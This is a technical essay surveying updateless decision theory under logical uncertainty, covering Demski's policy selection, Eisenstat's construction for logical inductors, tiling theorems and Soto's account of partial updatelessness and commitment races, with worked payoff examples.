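XOR blackmail tests whether an agent pays for good news. An accurate predictor knows whether a rare disaster is about to strike the agent. If either the disaster will happen or the agent would pay on receiving a letter demanding $1,000, but not both (hence "XOR"), she sends the letter. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would cost the agent $1,000,000.

| Policy | Disaster (1%) | No disaster (99%) | Average loss |
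|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | Letter, lose $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Never pay | Letter, lose $1,000,000 | No letter, lose nothing | $10,000 |

An updateful EDT agent pays. Once it has the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that there is no disaster, so it compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000. But the disaster is equally likely whether the agent's policy is to pay or to refuse, and the only effect of being willing to pay is to attract letters in the 99% of cases where there is no disaster.

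To pose this problem to an agent built on an inductor, Demski adds the letter directly to what the inductor treats as proven. The predictor consults a simulated copy of the agent that has "received" the letter, whether or not she actually sends one. When the agent selects its policy, it can see that neither choice changes the chance of disaster, so it converges to ignoring the letter.

### Where the claims weaken

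For the prisoner's dilemma, Demski guesses that the agent might settle on a policy he calls NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly above its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. Two NicerBots would therefore push each other toward certain cooperation. NicerBot also gives other players a reason to cooperate. Under the payoffs used for the twins (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when one player defects alone), a player who raises its probability of cooperating by ten percentage points loses 0.1 but gains 0.2 when NicerBot raises its own probability to match.

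They don't quite reach a stable point. If NicerBot adds five percentage points, an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time already gets full cooperation, so it averages 2.05 instead of 2. Some agents built on logical inductors would defect against NicerBot anyway. A shrewd opponent might defect until the agent adopted a still more generous policy. Demski did not know what would happen if the two players had different early stages.

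Policy selection fails outright on Troll Bridge, if his argument is correct. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of exploration. Once the early prices are consistent enough, the argument from Löb's theorem applies to them too. The early stage proves that crossing ends in an explosion, and the agent stops crossing except when it explores.

A slower f only postpones this, because any f that keeps growing will eventually reach the proof. An f that stopped growing might never reach it, but then the beliefs used to choose the agent's policies would stop improving. Demski calls the argument a proof sketch that he had not checked in detail, and the earlier doubts about using Löb's theorem on a logical inductor also apply here.

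### An earlier proposal based on averages

Earlier in 2017, Demski had proposed a method with a short proof but much stronger assumptions. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* assumes that the problem of counterfactuals is already solved. The agent has a set of axioms that correctly determines how much it would have earned under any strategy, and it trusts those axioms more than its own intuition. This assumes away the five-and-ten problem but doesn't help with counterlogical mugging, because the correct consequences of paying would not include the digit turning out odd.

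Demski therefore has the agent judge strategies by their average results over a series of problems. The agent starts with a finite set of strategies and a small margin. Before each problem, it calculates the average utility that each strategy would have earned so far. It switches to the strategy with the highest average only if that average exceeds its current strategy's by more than the margin. If Omega asks about consecutive digits of pi, and half of them are even, a strategy of paying when asked averages $45 per problem. The agent adopts this strategy and pays even when it knows the digit.

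By the theorem, the agent's long-run average falls short of the best strategy's by no more than the margin. The theorem requires every strategy's average to approach a limit, and any two ways of acting that agree from some point onward to have the same long-run average. Since the averages approach limits, there is a time after which none of them moves by as much as half the margin. After at most one more switch, no other strategy can get ahead by the full margin, so the agent keeps the same strategy forever. By the second requirement, its earlier switches then don't affect its long-run average.

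If the effects of early choices last, the method can fail badly. Suppose choosing A on the first problem doubles every later payoff. The agent doesn't take this into account when choosing.

Whether the agent pays also depends on which series the problem belongs to. If the series contains only the problems with even digits, paying loses $10 on average, so the agent refuses, even though Omega makes the same request. Demski compares the series to a prior because it sets the range of possibilities the agent prepares for. He suggests preferring the broader of two series but does not expect to find a universal one.

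In policy selection, the range of possibilities comes from the inductor's uncertainty at an early stage. Demski counts it as an advantage that the problem doesn't have to be part of a series for the agent to pay. The series still matters somewhat, because the agent learns from earlier problems and chooses one program for all the problems that share an early stage.

### Choosing the early stage

Policy selection replaces the choice of a series with the choice of f, and the method provides no way to determine which f is right. If the early stage comes too soon, the agent chooses its policy using foolish beliefs, but if it comes too late, the agent already has the knowledge that it would have done better to ignore.

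Another invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent's prices before stage 50 are too poor for it to choose sensible policies, and Omega keeps asking about digits that take 200 stages to work out. The table compares two functions that both set the early stage to 20 on problem 1,000.

| f(n), rounded | Policies become sensible | Agent stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| n/50 | About problem 2,500 | About problem 10,000 |
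| Twice the base-2 logarithm of n | About problem 28 million | About problem 10³⁰ |

With the first function, the agent pays for good reasons during a few thousand problems and then starts to refuse, because by then its early stage has computed the digits. With the second, it keeps paying almost indefinitely, but it has to get through 28 million problems under policies that may be terrible. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because anyone who wants to pay in muggings about easier facts must wait longer for reasonable policies. The results in the limit can't settle which function to choose, since they don't address how long a wait is acceptable.

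Stuart Armstrong suggested in the comments that the agent look for muggings at the very start of its reasoning and decide how to respond as soon as it finds one. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise a mugging or to decide sensibly about it. He agreed that ignoring the digit is fine as a special rule, but doubted that all information divides neatly into facts to use and facts to ignore. A policy can also specify how to respond to a fact, which is why he has the agent choose among programs.

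*Doubts about Updatelessness* gives a partial rule for what an agent should learn before it selects a policy. As in the mugging with demonstration flips, the agent gains by first learning every fact that Omega's imagined case does not change.

The function f can't apply this rule, because it separates facts by how long they take to calculate. Learning a hard fact late may do little harm if Omega leaves that fact alone, since the selected program can still respond to it. But if Omega alters an easy fact, the agent will have learned it before selecting a policy, and there may be no setting of f that is early enough to prevent this and still keeps the early beliefs sensible.

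### More layers

Richard Ngo asked whether a still earlier stage could help. The inductor would first run to stage f(f(n)), and its prices there would determine how to use stage f(n) to choose the policy for stage n. With the logarithmic function in the table, an agent whose early stage is 20 would have 9 as its even earlier stage. The digit that took 10 stages to work out is not yet settled at stage 9, so an agent guided by the prices at that stage would pay in that mugging too.

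But the beliefs at stage 9 are worse than those at stage 20, and the final decision now depends on them. Martín Soto, who has worked on such designs with Demski, replied that extra layers protect better against harmful knowledge but also let through more silly decisions from the earliest layer. Some arrangements may work better than others for the problems agents actually meet, but in his view none avoids the earlier objection that no general rule can pick the right stage.

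*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* presents the same difficulty as a dilemma for any procedure that decides which information to use. If the procedure depends on all the information, the agent has already lost the advantage of not using it. If it doesn't, the agent is updateless in the ordinary way and must rely on its initial beliefs.

This seems right about procedures that must work everywhere, but a choice of f could still suit a particular range of problems. Demski made a similar point in his reply to Ngo, saying he would prefer to respect people's intuitions about which facts to be updateless about. An agent that learns too much can miss chances to cooperate with others who reason as it does. *Predictable Exploration* had already asked which stage is the earliest that one could safely trust with any power, and conceded that nobody knew what "sensible" should mean there.

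### A policy the agent can't reconsider

The method so far treats each problem as a single decision, and the agent cares only about the current problem. This leaves open whether the agent is reflectively stable. In the example with f(n) = n/50, if the agent on problem 1,000 cared about problem 11,000, it would want its later self to pay for a 200-stage digit there. The later self will refuse, so the earlier one would have a reason to bind it to paying.

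For a problem with several steps, Demski proposes selecting one policy for the whole sequence. The policy is a program that takes the inductor's current prices and the agent's observations as input at each step. He expects that it would seldom have reason to replace itself with another program that runs about as fast, because it could use the inductor to predict what the other program would do, and do that. He thinks a result along these lines is probably provable, but he did not prove one, and he set aside cases where Omega pays agents to rewrite themselves.

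Even so, the agent's stability would be disappointing, because it would come from choosing a policy once, using poor beliefs, and keeping it however much the agent learns during the problem. The policy might include working out what better policies would do and imitating them, but it might not. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without wanting to bind its later self, and he thought policy selection was unlikely to provide one.

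In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, one participant argued that theories without reflective stability are a waste of time, since an AI that could rewrite itself wouldn't keep them for long. Demski replied that stability and uncertainty about mathematics might be incompatible, in which case one might have to give up stability and look for another way to get its benefits.

### Demski's later doubts

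By 2018, Demski thought the two kinds of problem that policy selection solves might need separate methods. He thought a theory might be able to guarantee good results in Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent itself gains, but he expected any method for counterlogical mugging to be a messy compromise like policy selection.

A reader questioned the word "messy". Leonard Savage's theorem, a standard justification for maximising expected utility, applies to policies as well as single acts, so choosing a policy seems respectable. Demski answered that the difficulty is deciding how much to think before choosing one.

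*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* takes this further and suggests that UDT may be wrong in spirit as well as in detail. It compares policy selection with UDT 2, a successor to UDT 1.1 that also treats policies as programs but decides how long to think before choosing one. Nobody has defined UDT 2 precisely. Policy selection fixes the thinking time in advance, though it can select a program that thinks longer and then chooses again. This could make the exact choice of f less important, but only if the early beliefs are good enough that it chooses to wait. In both approaches, thinking longer is a kind of updating, which UDT was meant to avoid.

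Other agents add a second difficulty, the commitment race. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. If two agents commit before learning about each other, both may drive straight. Demski concludes that two such agents are in "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Choosing a policy early is also harder than choosing an action late, because the agent has more options to consider and less time to consider them.

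In most accounts of coordination, players learn to coordinate through repeated play, which may be only imagined. Demski thinks that even agents who cooperate by proving things about each other fit this pattern. FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, behaves like a player who cooperates in every round until the other defects. If coordination requires this kind of learning, agents that choose their policies before learning about each other have no reason to expect to coordinate. A shared prior would help, but an agent that has set aside what it knows can't tell whether the others have set aside the same things.

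Demski still thought that agents should be updateless about empirical facts. For logical facts, he suggested that an agent might learn to be updateless, by starting with methods that learn well and aiming for the right behavior in the problems that motivated UDT. He was uncomfortable treating the two kinds of fact so differently, because he didn't think they could be cleanly separated.

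## Describing mathematical learning as Bayesian updating

An updateless agent could treat logical and empirical facts alike if learning mathematics were a kind of observation. UDT has to treat it as one anyway, because a policy assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. An agent watching a coin can observe heads or tails. An agent that spends an hour thinking about a digit of pi may see and hear nothing, yet finish with different beliefs. Defining a policy for that hour therefore requires specifying what the agent observed.

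One candidate for the observation is the set of theorems the agent has proved, which Garrabrant used in his design based on universal inductors. That design failed because an inductor can learn a digit without conditioning on any theorem about it, once some of its traders have calculated it. Demski and colleagues therefore propose treating the agent's whole state of belief as the observation, which includes the partial inferences that a list of known propositions leaves out. For a logical inductor, this is the complete list of its prices on a given day. A policy then assigns an action to every price list the agent might have. For example, the policy might be to bet on even if the price of "the digit is even" is above 50 cents.

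### More price lists than sentences

UDT compares policies by averaging over the possible observations, so it needs a probability for each one. If the observations are price lists, the agent needs a probability for every list it might have tomorrow. But a logical inductor prices only finitely many sentences on any day, and a sentence that states all those prices is far longer than any of the sentences priced. For example, a market that prices sentences in order of length could price a million of them before reaching any longer than a few dozen symbols, but a sentence stating a million prices would need at least a million symbols.

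Giving each list a short name would not help, because there are too many lists. Suppose a market prices only ten logically unrelated sentences and rounds each price to the nearest tenth. It has 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, possible price lists, and it would need to price a sentence about each one. Each additional unrelated sentence multiplies the number of lists by 11.

Demski and colleagues call this a problem of size. It also makes UDT 1.1 look hopeless here, since with two actions there would be 2^(26 billion) policies to compare. The paper instead aims to adapt UDT 1.0, which considers one answer at a time.

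### Eisenstat's construction

Sam Eisenstat proposed a way around the size problem in unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe. His method, which he calls Bayesian Logical Induction, takes an existing logical inductor and adds beliefs about the inductor's future prices.

The starting inductor's prices must obey the basic rules of probability every day. Every sentence that is true by its form alone, such as "A or not A", must have a price of $1, and if A and B contradict each other by their form, the price of "A or B" must be the sum of their prices. An ordinary inductor's early prices can break these rules.

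On each day, Eisenstat divides sentences into small ones, which the market prices, and large ones, which it doesn't. In the standard construction, the small sentences are those that some trader buys or sells that day. The inductor's guarantees don't depend on the prices of the large sentences, so he can choose those prices freely. The number of small sentences must grow faster than any fixed power of the day number, or efficient traders could keep trading sentences whose prices he chose.

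A sentence such as "tomorrow's price list will be Q", with Q written out in full, is large. Eisenstat sets the prices of these sentences using four rules:

1. Small sentences keep the inductor's prices, after rounding.
2. Given that some later day's list will be Q, today's probability for a sentence is whatever price Q gives it.
3. Given the lists for several later days, today's probability for a sentence is its price in the latest one.
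4. Today's price for each sentence equals the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by today's probabilities for the lists that contain them.

In symbols, the fourth rule is

P(φ) = Σ P(Q) × Q[φ],

where P(φ) is today's price for the sentence φ, P(Q) is today's probability that tomorrow's list will be Q, Q[φ] is the price of φ in that list, and the sum covers every possible list.

Suppose "the digit is even" costs 50 cents today and will cost either 20 or 80 cents tomorrow. If w is the probability of 20 cents, the rule requires 0.2w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.5, so w must be 1/2. If today's price were 60 cents, w would have to be 1/3. The same probabilities must also make every other sentence's expected price tomorrow equal its price today. For example, suppose w is 1/2 and "the digit is divisible by 4" costs 30 cents today. If it would cost 10 cents on the list where "the digit is even"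 costs 20, it has to cost 50 cents on the list where "the digit is even" costs 80.

Without this balance, an agent could make trades on which it expects to lose money. Suppose it sells a share for 50 cents today while expecting the price to average 60 cents tomorrow. Anyone could buy the share and sell it back a day later, gaining 10 cents on average by the agent's own estimate. Ordinary logical inductors learn to avoid this kind of mistake. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), they do not, on net, expect their future beliefs to be wrong in any particular direction. Eisenstat's fourth rule goes further because it applies exactly and every day, and it uses a probability for each complete list.

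The next day, the price turns out to be 80 cents. The agent can describe the change as an ordinary update. By the second rule, its probability for "even" the day before, given that it would have this list a day later, was already 0.8. It has now learned that this is its list, which is the observation UDT was missing, and conditioning on that gives 0.8. The traders' calculations still produce the new prices, but the agent's beliefs change as a Bayesian's would on reading the list.

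Pettigrew's superconditioning offers the same kind of fix, because it also treats a change of belief as conditioning within a larger set of possibilities. Eisenstat makes that set explicit by adding sentences about the agent's own future prices.

### Rounding the prices

Prices could otherwise be any numbers between 0 and 1, so Eisenstat rounds them to leave finitely many possible lists for each day. The list has to be rounded as a whole, because rounding each price separately can make the prices inconsistent. For example, if three mutually exclusive sentences that cover every possibility each cost a third of a dollar, rounding each price to the nearest tenth would make the total 90 cents instead of $1. The rounding must also quickly become finer over time, because traders could exploit persistent errors.

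The modified inductor must eventually learn its past price lists as facts, so the deductive process, which supplies the market with theorems, must also supply the sentence recording each day's list. This makes no difference on the day itself, because the sentence is then too long for the market to price, but the market will price it later.

Demski and colleagues also suggest a version without rounding, which replaces the sum over lists with an integral over a continuous range of them. The agent asks how likely tomorrow's prices are to fall within a small distance of a list, rather than match it exactly, and then lets that distance shrink to zero. They measure the distance with a standard formula for how much two probability distributions differ. As printed, their integral needs a normalising factor, because without one it shrinks to zero along with the distance, whatever the agent believes.

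### What the price lists give to UDT

An agent could use price lists to choose a policy. In an invented example, someone will pay the agent $10 tomorrow for correctly naming whether a digit is even or odd. Today's prices imply that the two are equally likely, and tomorrow "even" will cost 20, 50 or 80 cents. The fourth rule requires 20 and 80 cents to have the same probability, but it doesn't determine that probability.

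| Probabilities of 20, 50 and 80 cents | Expected winnings from following tomorrow's price | Expected winnings from going against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | $8.00 | $2.00 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | $6.50 | $3.50 |
| 1/100, 98/100, 1/100 | $5.06 | $4.94 |
| 0, 1, 0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |

In the first three rows, the best policy is to follow tomorrow's price, although the agent's expectations about that price differ greatly between them. The agent's answer to the list with "even" at 80 cents affects only what it wins when it has that list. Unless the list's probability is zero, it multiplies the value of both answers equally, so it can't change which is better.

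This matters because an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues hope that an agent uncertain about calculations will act on what it learns unless it expects to gain by not doing so, as in the mugging with demonstration flips. If its observations are price lists, an agent whose early guesses about its future prices are poor can still use those prices well when they arrive. It would also avoid the mistake of the earlier agent, which distrusted a correct program on its first day and contradicted it forever. Once the market has learned that the program is reliable, its prices reflect this, and the second rule makes the agent accept those prices.

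But the agent accepts them because the rule requires it, whether or not they are reasonable. If the inductor's prices on day 23 are unreasonable, an agent that knows the list for that day but no later list has to believe what it implies. The third rule doesn't let the agent prefer the more sensible list from day 22. It can recover when better prices arrive, but it may already have acted on the bad ones.

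In the counterlogical mugging, the agent's answer to one list affects what it receives when it has another, so the probabilities of the lists do matter. Suppose the inductor will have settled the digit by tomorrow, so that "even" will cost either $1 or nothing. Let w be the probability of the list in which it costs $1. The fourth rule makes w equal to today's price. If Omega's gift depends on the agent's policy in the usual way, a policy of paying when "even" costs $1 is worth 100(1 − w) − 10w = 100 − 110w dollars. At a price of 50 cents, this is $45. If the early market had priced "even" at an unreasonable 95 cents, the policy would be worth −$4.50, and the agent would refuse to pay. The construction gives the agent a prior over its later beliefs, but that prior is no more sensible about the digit than the early market's price.

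### An agent certain that nothing will change

The last row of the parity table shows the main flaw in the construction. In that row, the agent is certain that tomorrow's price will be the same as today's. Demski and colleagues point out that this certainty satisfies the rules for every sentence and every day. If the agent gives probability 1 to a list that repeats today's prices, the average of tomorrow's prices equals today's.

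Such an agent sees no value in thinking. In the parity example, it would pay nothing to wait for tomorrow's price before answering, because it expects no change. An agent that gave equal chances to 20 and 80 cents would pay up to $3. Choosing a policy works no better than making plans, because the agent's answer to a list it gives probability zero has no effect on its expected winnings. A policy of answering "odd" if "even" rises to 80 cents therefore ties for best under its prior, and the agent may follow it.

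The change to 80 cents is also no longer a Bayesian update in the usual sense, because the agent gave it probability zero. Eisenstat's second rule avoids dividing by zero only by stipulating what the agent would believe after such an event.

The agent's beliefs about short sentences may contradict what it is certain of. Let S be the sentence "the price of 'even' will be different tomorrow", and suppose that S is short enough for the market to price and that its price is 90 cents. Conditioning on the list that repeats today's prices leaves S at 90 cents, because that is its price on the list. The agent is then certain that no price will change, yet 90 percent confident that the price of "even" will. None of the four rules forbids this, because none connects S with the long sentences that describe tomorrow's lists.

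In ordinary logical induction this mistake would do no harm, because traders would punish an inductor that kept making it until the inductor learned that its prices do change. But this protects only the prices of small sentences. Eisenstat's construction was supposed to define what makes the prices of large sentences reasonable, and Demski and colleagues consider it incomplete in that respect.

A related difficulty remains even if one rules out this extreme case. By the fourth rule, today's price for a sentence is at least the probability of any list multiplied by the sentence's price on that list. If a sentence costs 10 cents today, a list on which it rises to 90 cents can therefore have a probability of at most 1/9. If the sentence costs nothing today, every list on which it has a positive price must have probability zero. An ordinary inductor's price can fall to zero and recover, so the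 agent will assign probability zero to some recoveries that happen, however one chooses the other probabilities.

### What the 2023 project set out to find

Martín Soto and Demski had already tried to add enough conditions to logical induction to support UDT. Soto lists the resulting technical report, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, as a working paper written with Demski and Alex Appel for a symposium in 2023. Nora and Dusan write in *Retrospective*, their review of the summer research fellowship that hosted the project, that the project's main goal was an algorithm with properties the researchers had defined only loosely. The researchers also tried to find out which of those properties are mathematically possible and which conflict.

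Soto has since said that he and Demski initially hoped for an agent that would get the full benefit of new information and also the strategic benefit of not letting information change its choices. In the counterlogical mugging, the first would mean keeping the $10 after calculating that the digit is even, and the second would mean being an agent that pays, so that Omega gives it $100 when the digit is odd. A policy specifies only one action for the belief state in which the agent knows the digit is even, so the agent can't both refuse and pay. Soto came to regard the original aim as impossible by definition.

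This means an agent can't get both benefits from the same fact, but it might still be able to use its knowledge in the parity bet and disregard it in the mugging, which is the aim of Demski's policy selection. Soto now favours a version of that method. He thinks any problem it can't solve has no solution, because an agent has to trade the benefits of updating against those of not updating.

The project produced an algorithm. Nora and Dusan report that it had many of the desired properties but lacked some important ones, and that the researchers drew general conclusions about updateless theories from this failure. Demski and colleagues were harsher in 2025, writing that the extra conditions made it possible to specify a version of UDT for logical inductors, but "not a very good one", and that the work didn't lead to a tiling theorem showing that an agent would want to keep following that version.

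### Reasoning about answers to price lists

Eisenstat's rules specify what the agent believes given that it will have a particular price list. UDT 1.0 also requires beliefs about what would follow if the agent answered that list in a particular way. To value paying in the counterlogical mugging, the agent has to assume "if my list prices 'even' at $1, I pay" and estimate its winnings. This assumption refers to a complete price list, so it too is a large sentence, and the four rules don't constrain the agent's beliefs about its consequences. An agent with sensible probabilities for the two lists could still believe that Omega's gift doesn't depend on its answer, in which case it would value paying at −$5 instead of $45.

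The market may already assign reasonable probabilities to sentences about the consequences of paying in general, which are short enough for traders to reach. Demski and colleagues conjecture that two further constraints would extend this knowledge to the large sentences.

One is that the agent's expectation for the sum of two uncertain quantities, A + B, should equal the sum of its expectations for A and for B. For example, let A be what the agent receives from Omega in the mugging and B be what it gives Omega, counted as a negative number. An agent with a policy of paying may correctly expect A to be $50 and B to be −$5, yet its expectation for the total, which determines its decision, may be unrelated to these. If expectations must add up, it has to expect a total of $45. The agent can then work out the value of an answer from smaller pieces that the market can price, even if a sentence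 about the total would be too long to price.

Soto proposed the other constraint, universal instantiation. In logic, this is the step from "everything has this property" to "this particular thing has it". As a constraint on beliefs, it requires the agent to be at least as confident of each instance of a general claim as of the claim itself, even if the instance is a long sentence. For example, an agent might be 99 percent confident that, for every price list, if it would pay when given that list, Omega forecasts that it would. This general claim is short, but the same claim about one particular list may run to millions of symbols. The agent must still be at least 99 percent confident of it.

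Universal instantiation doesn't by itself give the agent the conditional probability it needs. In logic's sense of "if", the sentence "If I would pay on this list, Omega forecasts it" is true whenever the agent would not pay, so an agent could be very confident of it merely because it expects to refuse. Suppose the agent is 99 percent confident of the sentence and assigns probability a to paying. The probability that it pays without Omega having forecast it is then at most 1 percent, so the probability of the forecast given that it pays is at least 1 − 0.01/a.

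| Probability that the agent would pay | Lowest possible probability of the forecast, given that it pays |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 0% |

The constraint is strong for answers the agent might well give, but weak or empty for answers it has almost ruled out. The same weakness made spurious proofs possible. Universal instantiation would need to be combined with something that keeps the agent unsure of its answers, or with a separate theory of counterfactuals.

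Demski and colleagues offer the two constraints very tentatively. They conjecture that some version of the constraints would let UDT 1.0 work with uncertainty about calculations and lead to tiling theorems that are more realistic, "if still woefully unrealistic". They don't prove that any inductor can satisfy the constraints together with Eisenstat's rules, or show that the constraints exclude the agent that expects its prices never to change. Requiring expectations to add up doesn't exclude that agent, because one whose expectations add up today can expect to have the same ones tomorrow.

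### Work on tiling since 2025

The conjectures are a little older than the paper's date of March 2025. *Understanding Trust Project Update* explains that Demski drafted the paper in 2024 and used it as the starting point for a project with four participants in the spring of 2025. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became co-authors. *Seeking Collaborators*, his call for participants, set the aim of developing reflectively stable decision theories inspired by UDT and trying to prove tiling theorems for them.

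The main advance Demski reports from the follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, is that it treats self-modification more realistically. This change isn't relevant to the question of what the agent observes when it thinks.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the unreviewed note that claims to weaken the third tiling theorem's strongest assumption, deals with mathematical uncertainty more directly. It identifies four places where the theorem relies on logical omniscience and claims that a single condition on the agent's inductor can replace all four. The inductor would have to meet this condition only for the smallest family of sentences that the proof needs, which would be much easier than making all of its large beliefs reasonable.

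The note keeps the axiom that branch probabilities are independent, where a branch is one of the things the agent might observe. It claims that one can drop this axiom by settling for bounded optimality, which means doing as well as possible with limited computing power. If "independence" means that the agent's answers don't affect how likely each branch is, the axiom excludes transparent Newcomb, where a policy of taking both boxes makes the agent much less likely to see the million.

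Demski has since written that he has many ideas for another tiling theorem but has found it hard to narrow them down to an achievable next step. He still regards the nature of an agent's prior as one of the main philosophical questions for anyone who accepts UDT. One open question he gives as an example is which mathematical truths the prior should already contain.

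## Which facts an agent should let change its choices

An agent will learn mathematical facts beyond what its prior contains, and it must decide whether to let each one affect its choices. Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that this involves a trade-off that no decision theory can remove. An agent that lets a fact affect its choices can adapt to it. But other agents may exploit how it adapts, and it can no longer coordinate with the versions of itself that would have learned something different.

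I. J. Good's 1967 theorem seems to rule out any such loss, because it implies that free information never lowers an ordinary decision-maker's expected utility. Pettigrew used the theorem to work out when a calculation is worth the effort.

### When free information does harm

Let u(a) be the utility of taking action a, and let x be a result the agent could learn before choosing. Good's theorem is the inequality

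Σ P(x) × max E(u(a) | x) ≥ max E(u(a)),

where each maximum is over the available actions and the sum covers every possible result. The right side is what the agent expects if it chooses now, and the left side is what it expects if it learns x first. The left side can't be smaller, because after any result the agent could still take the action it would have taken without looking.

The proof assumes that looking uses no resources and doesn't change the agent's options, and that the agent conditions on what it finds and then maximises expected utility. It also assumes that the probabilities of the possible worlds and the payoffs within them don't depend on whether the agent looks or how it would respond.

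That last assumption can fail in the game of chicken. The payoffs below are invented, and each pair gives the agent's payoff first.

| | Other is aggressive | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is aggressive | −10, −10 | 3, 0 |
| Agent yields | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the agent thinks the other player will yield with probability 0.9, whatever the agent does. Aggression is then worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−10) = 1.7, and yielding is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If the agent could see the other player's choice first, it would be aggressive against a player who yields and would yield to one who is aggressive. That is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, which is 1 more than the agent can expect without looking.

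Now suppose the other player knows that the agent will look. The other player can then safely be aggressive, because the agent will see this and yield. The other player gets 3 and the agent gets 0. The agent's plan to look has reduced the probability that the other player yields from 0.9 to 0, so the free information has lowered the agent's expected payoff by 1.7.

### What learning a digit can cost

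Soto makes the same point with a digit of pi. Suppose an agent will face the usual counterlogical mugging with probability m, and otherwise a quiz that pays $10 for correctly naming the digit's parity. If the agent learns the digit and always uses it, it gets $10 in the quiz and nothing from the mugging. If it never learns the digit, it expects $5 from the quiz and $45 from the mugging. Learning is better only if 10(1 − m) > 5(1 − m) + 45m, or m < 1/10.

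An agent that foresees both situations can do well in both. Soto points out that it could commit to calculating the digit for the quiz and then forgetting it, or to learning the digit but ignoring it in the mugging. The trade-off is serious only if the agent can't tell in advance when using a fact will help it and when somebody will exploit that use. Soto thinks real agents are nearly always in that position, and may not even know which facts they could learn.

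Someone must also be able to predict the agent. Soto considers any prediction better than chance sufficient, but the accuracy needed depends on the stakes. If Omega's forecast is right with probability A whether or not the agent would pay, paying raises the chance of getting the $100 by 2A − 1. At the usual stakes, paying is worthwhile only if that increase exceeds 0.1, so Omega must be right more than 55% of the time. A reader suggested that agents could escape prediction by choosing at random or by running calculations that take too much computing power to simulate. That may protect an agent from bullies, but in the mugging an agent benefits when Omega can predict that it will pay.

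### Learning everything and deciding afterwards

Soto argues that an agent that learns everything before deciding which facts to use faces the same dilemma as policy selection. Suppose the agent has calculated that the digit is even, and Omega asks for $10. If the agent uses its current beliefs to decide whether to take the digit into account, it finds that doing so saves $10, so it refuses. If it uses its earlier beliefs, it ignores the digit and pays, but then it is updateless in the ordinary way.

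Keeping the fact in a separate part of the agent's mind doesn't obviously help. An isolated copy of the agent could calculate the digit and report only whether it is "safe" or "unsafe" for the agent to know. If the copy answers "unsafe" only when the digit is even, the agent can infer from the report whether the digit is even. If the copy answers "unsafe" about every digit Omega might use, the agent learns nothing about this one from the report, but somebody had to choose that rule beforehand.

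The argument works for any single fact, because the decision to use the fact either varies with it or doesn't. With several facts, the agent can let its use of one depend on another. It might pay if Omega drew the digit's position by lottery and refuse if Omega searched for an even digit. It then has to decide whether it is safe to respond to facts about Omega's method, and this chain of decisions must end in beliefs that the agent uses without having decided to. Soto's argument therefore rules out a procedure that works from every starting point, but Soto accepts that some procedures may work well for the beliefs that people or machines actually have.

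### Partial updatelessness

*Doubts about Updatelessness* distinguished full updatelessness from the partial kind that policy selection achieves. Soto has since given a formal account of the options in between. In this account, an agent updates on a fact if the fact is "upstream" of its choices, meaning that at least one choice would be different if the fact were. So even a follower of UDT updates on the sky's colour if its policy is to take an umbrella when the sky is grey, though most of the literature would call it updateless. An agent that updated on nothing in this sense would follow one fixed course of action.

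Soto defines an updateless commitment as a set of facts that the agent will not allow to affect its choices. If the agent could learn three facts, p, q and r, it has eight possible commitments, from ignoring none of them to ignoring all three. Ignoring p and q is more updateless than ignoring p alone. But ignoring only p is neither more nor less updateless than ignoring only q, because each lets the agent respond to a fact that the other excludes. The commitments therefore form a lattice, a structure in which some members rank above others and some pairs have no ranking, so an agent can't choose a commitment just by deciding how updateless to be.

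Facts also constrain one another. Let p be "digit A is even", q be "digit B is even" and r be "A and B have the same parity". Any two of these determine the third, so an agent that promises to ignore only r can still respond to r by using p and q. Promising to ignore just one of the three is the same as promising nothing, so the eight commitments reduce to five.

A real agent could learn infinitely many facts, so it has infinitely many sets of facts to choose from, but it can adopt only the sets that a finite program can describe. Some are easy to state, such as "ignore these ten facts" or "use only these ten facts". For others, the agent needs a program that examines each fact and accepts or rejects it. That program could be as simple as a search for a particular word or as complicated as a copy of the agent's own reasoning.

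The agent will not know everything such a program does. In Soto's formal account, the agent is aware of some programs and of some facts whose truth it doesn't know. For each program, it knows that the program accepts certain facts and rejects others, but it doesn't know about the rest. At each step it can think more about a program or stop and commit to it. But whether a program accepts a fact is itself a logical fact, so the agent is already learning mathematics when it compares commitments. It may therefore need to commit to a program it only partly understands.

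Readers proposed further options, such as using a fact only with a certain probability, or committing provisionally and cancelling only after a calculation that takes a lot of computation. Soto agreed that one could add these, but doubted that refining the formalism would help anyone decide which commitment to make. The definition also relies on logical counterfactuals, since it depends on what the agent would do if a mathematical fact were different. Soto thinks these counterfactuals depend on the observer, and sets the problem aside by fixing one observer's view.

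### Commitment races

In the game of chicken, choosing too early which facts to ignore can be disastrous. Suppose each of two agents believes that if it commits to aggression at once, the other has a 0.9 probability of yielding, because the other will probably learn of the commitment. Each expects a payoff of 1.7 from committing and 0.9 from yielding, so both commit and lose 10.

If each agent had thought the other's choice was independent of its own, it would have had no reason to hurry. It could have waited to see what the other did, with an expected value of 2.7. Agents race to commit only when they believe that waiting makes them easier to exploit. If w is the probability that the other agent yields to one known to look first, waiting has an expected value of 3w, so committing at once is better when w is below about 0.57.

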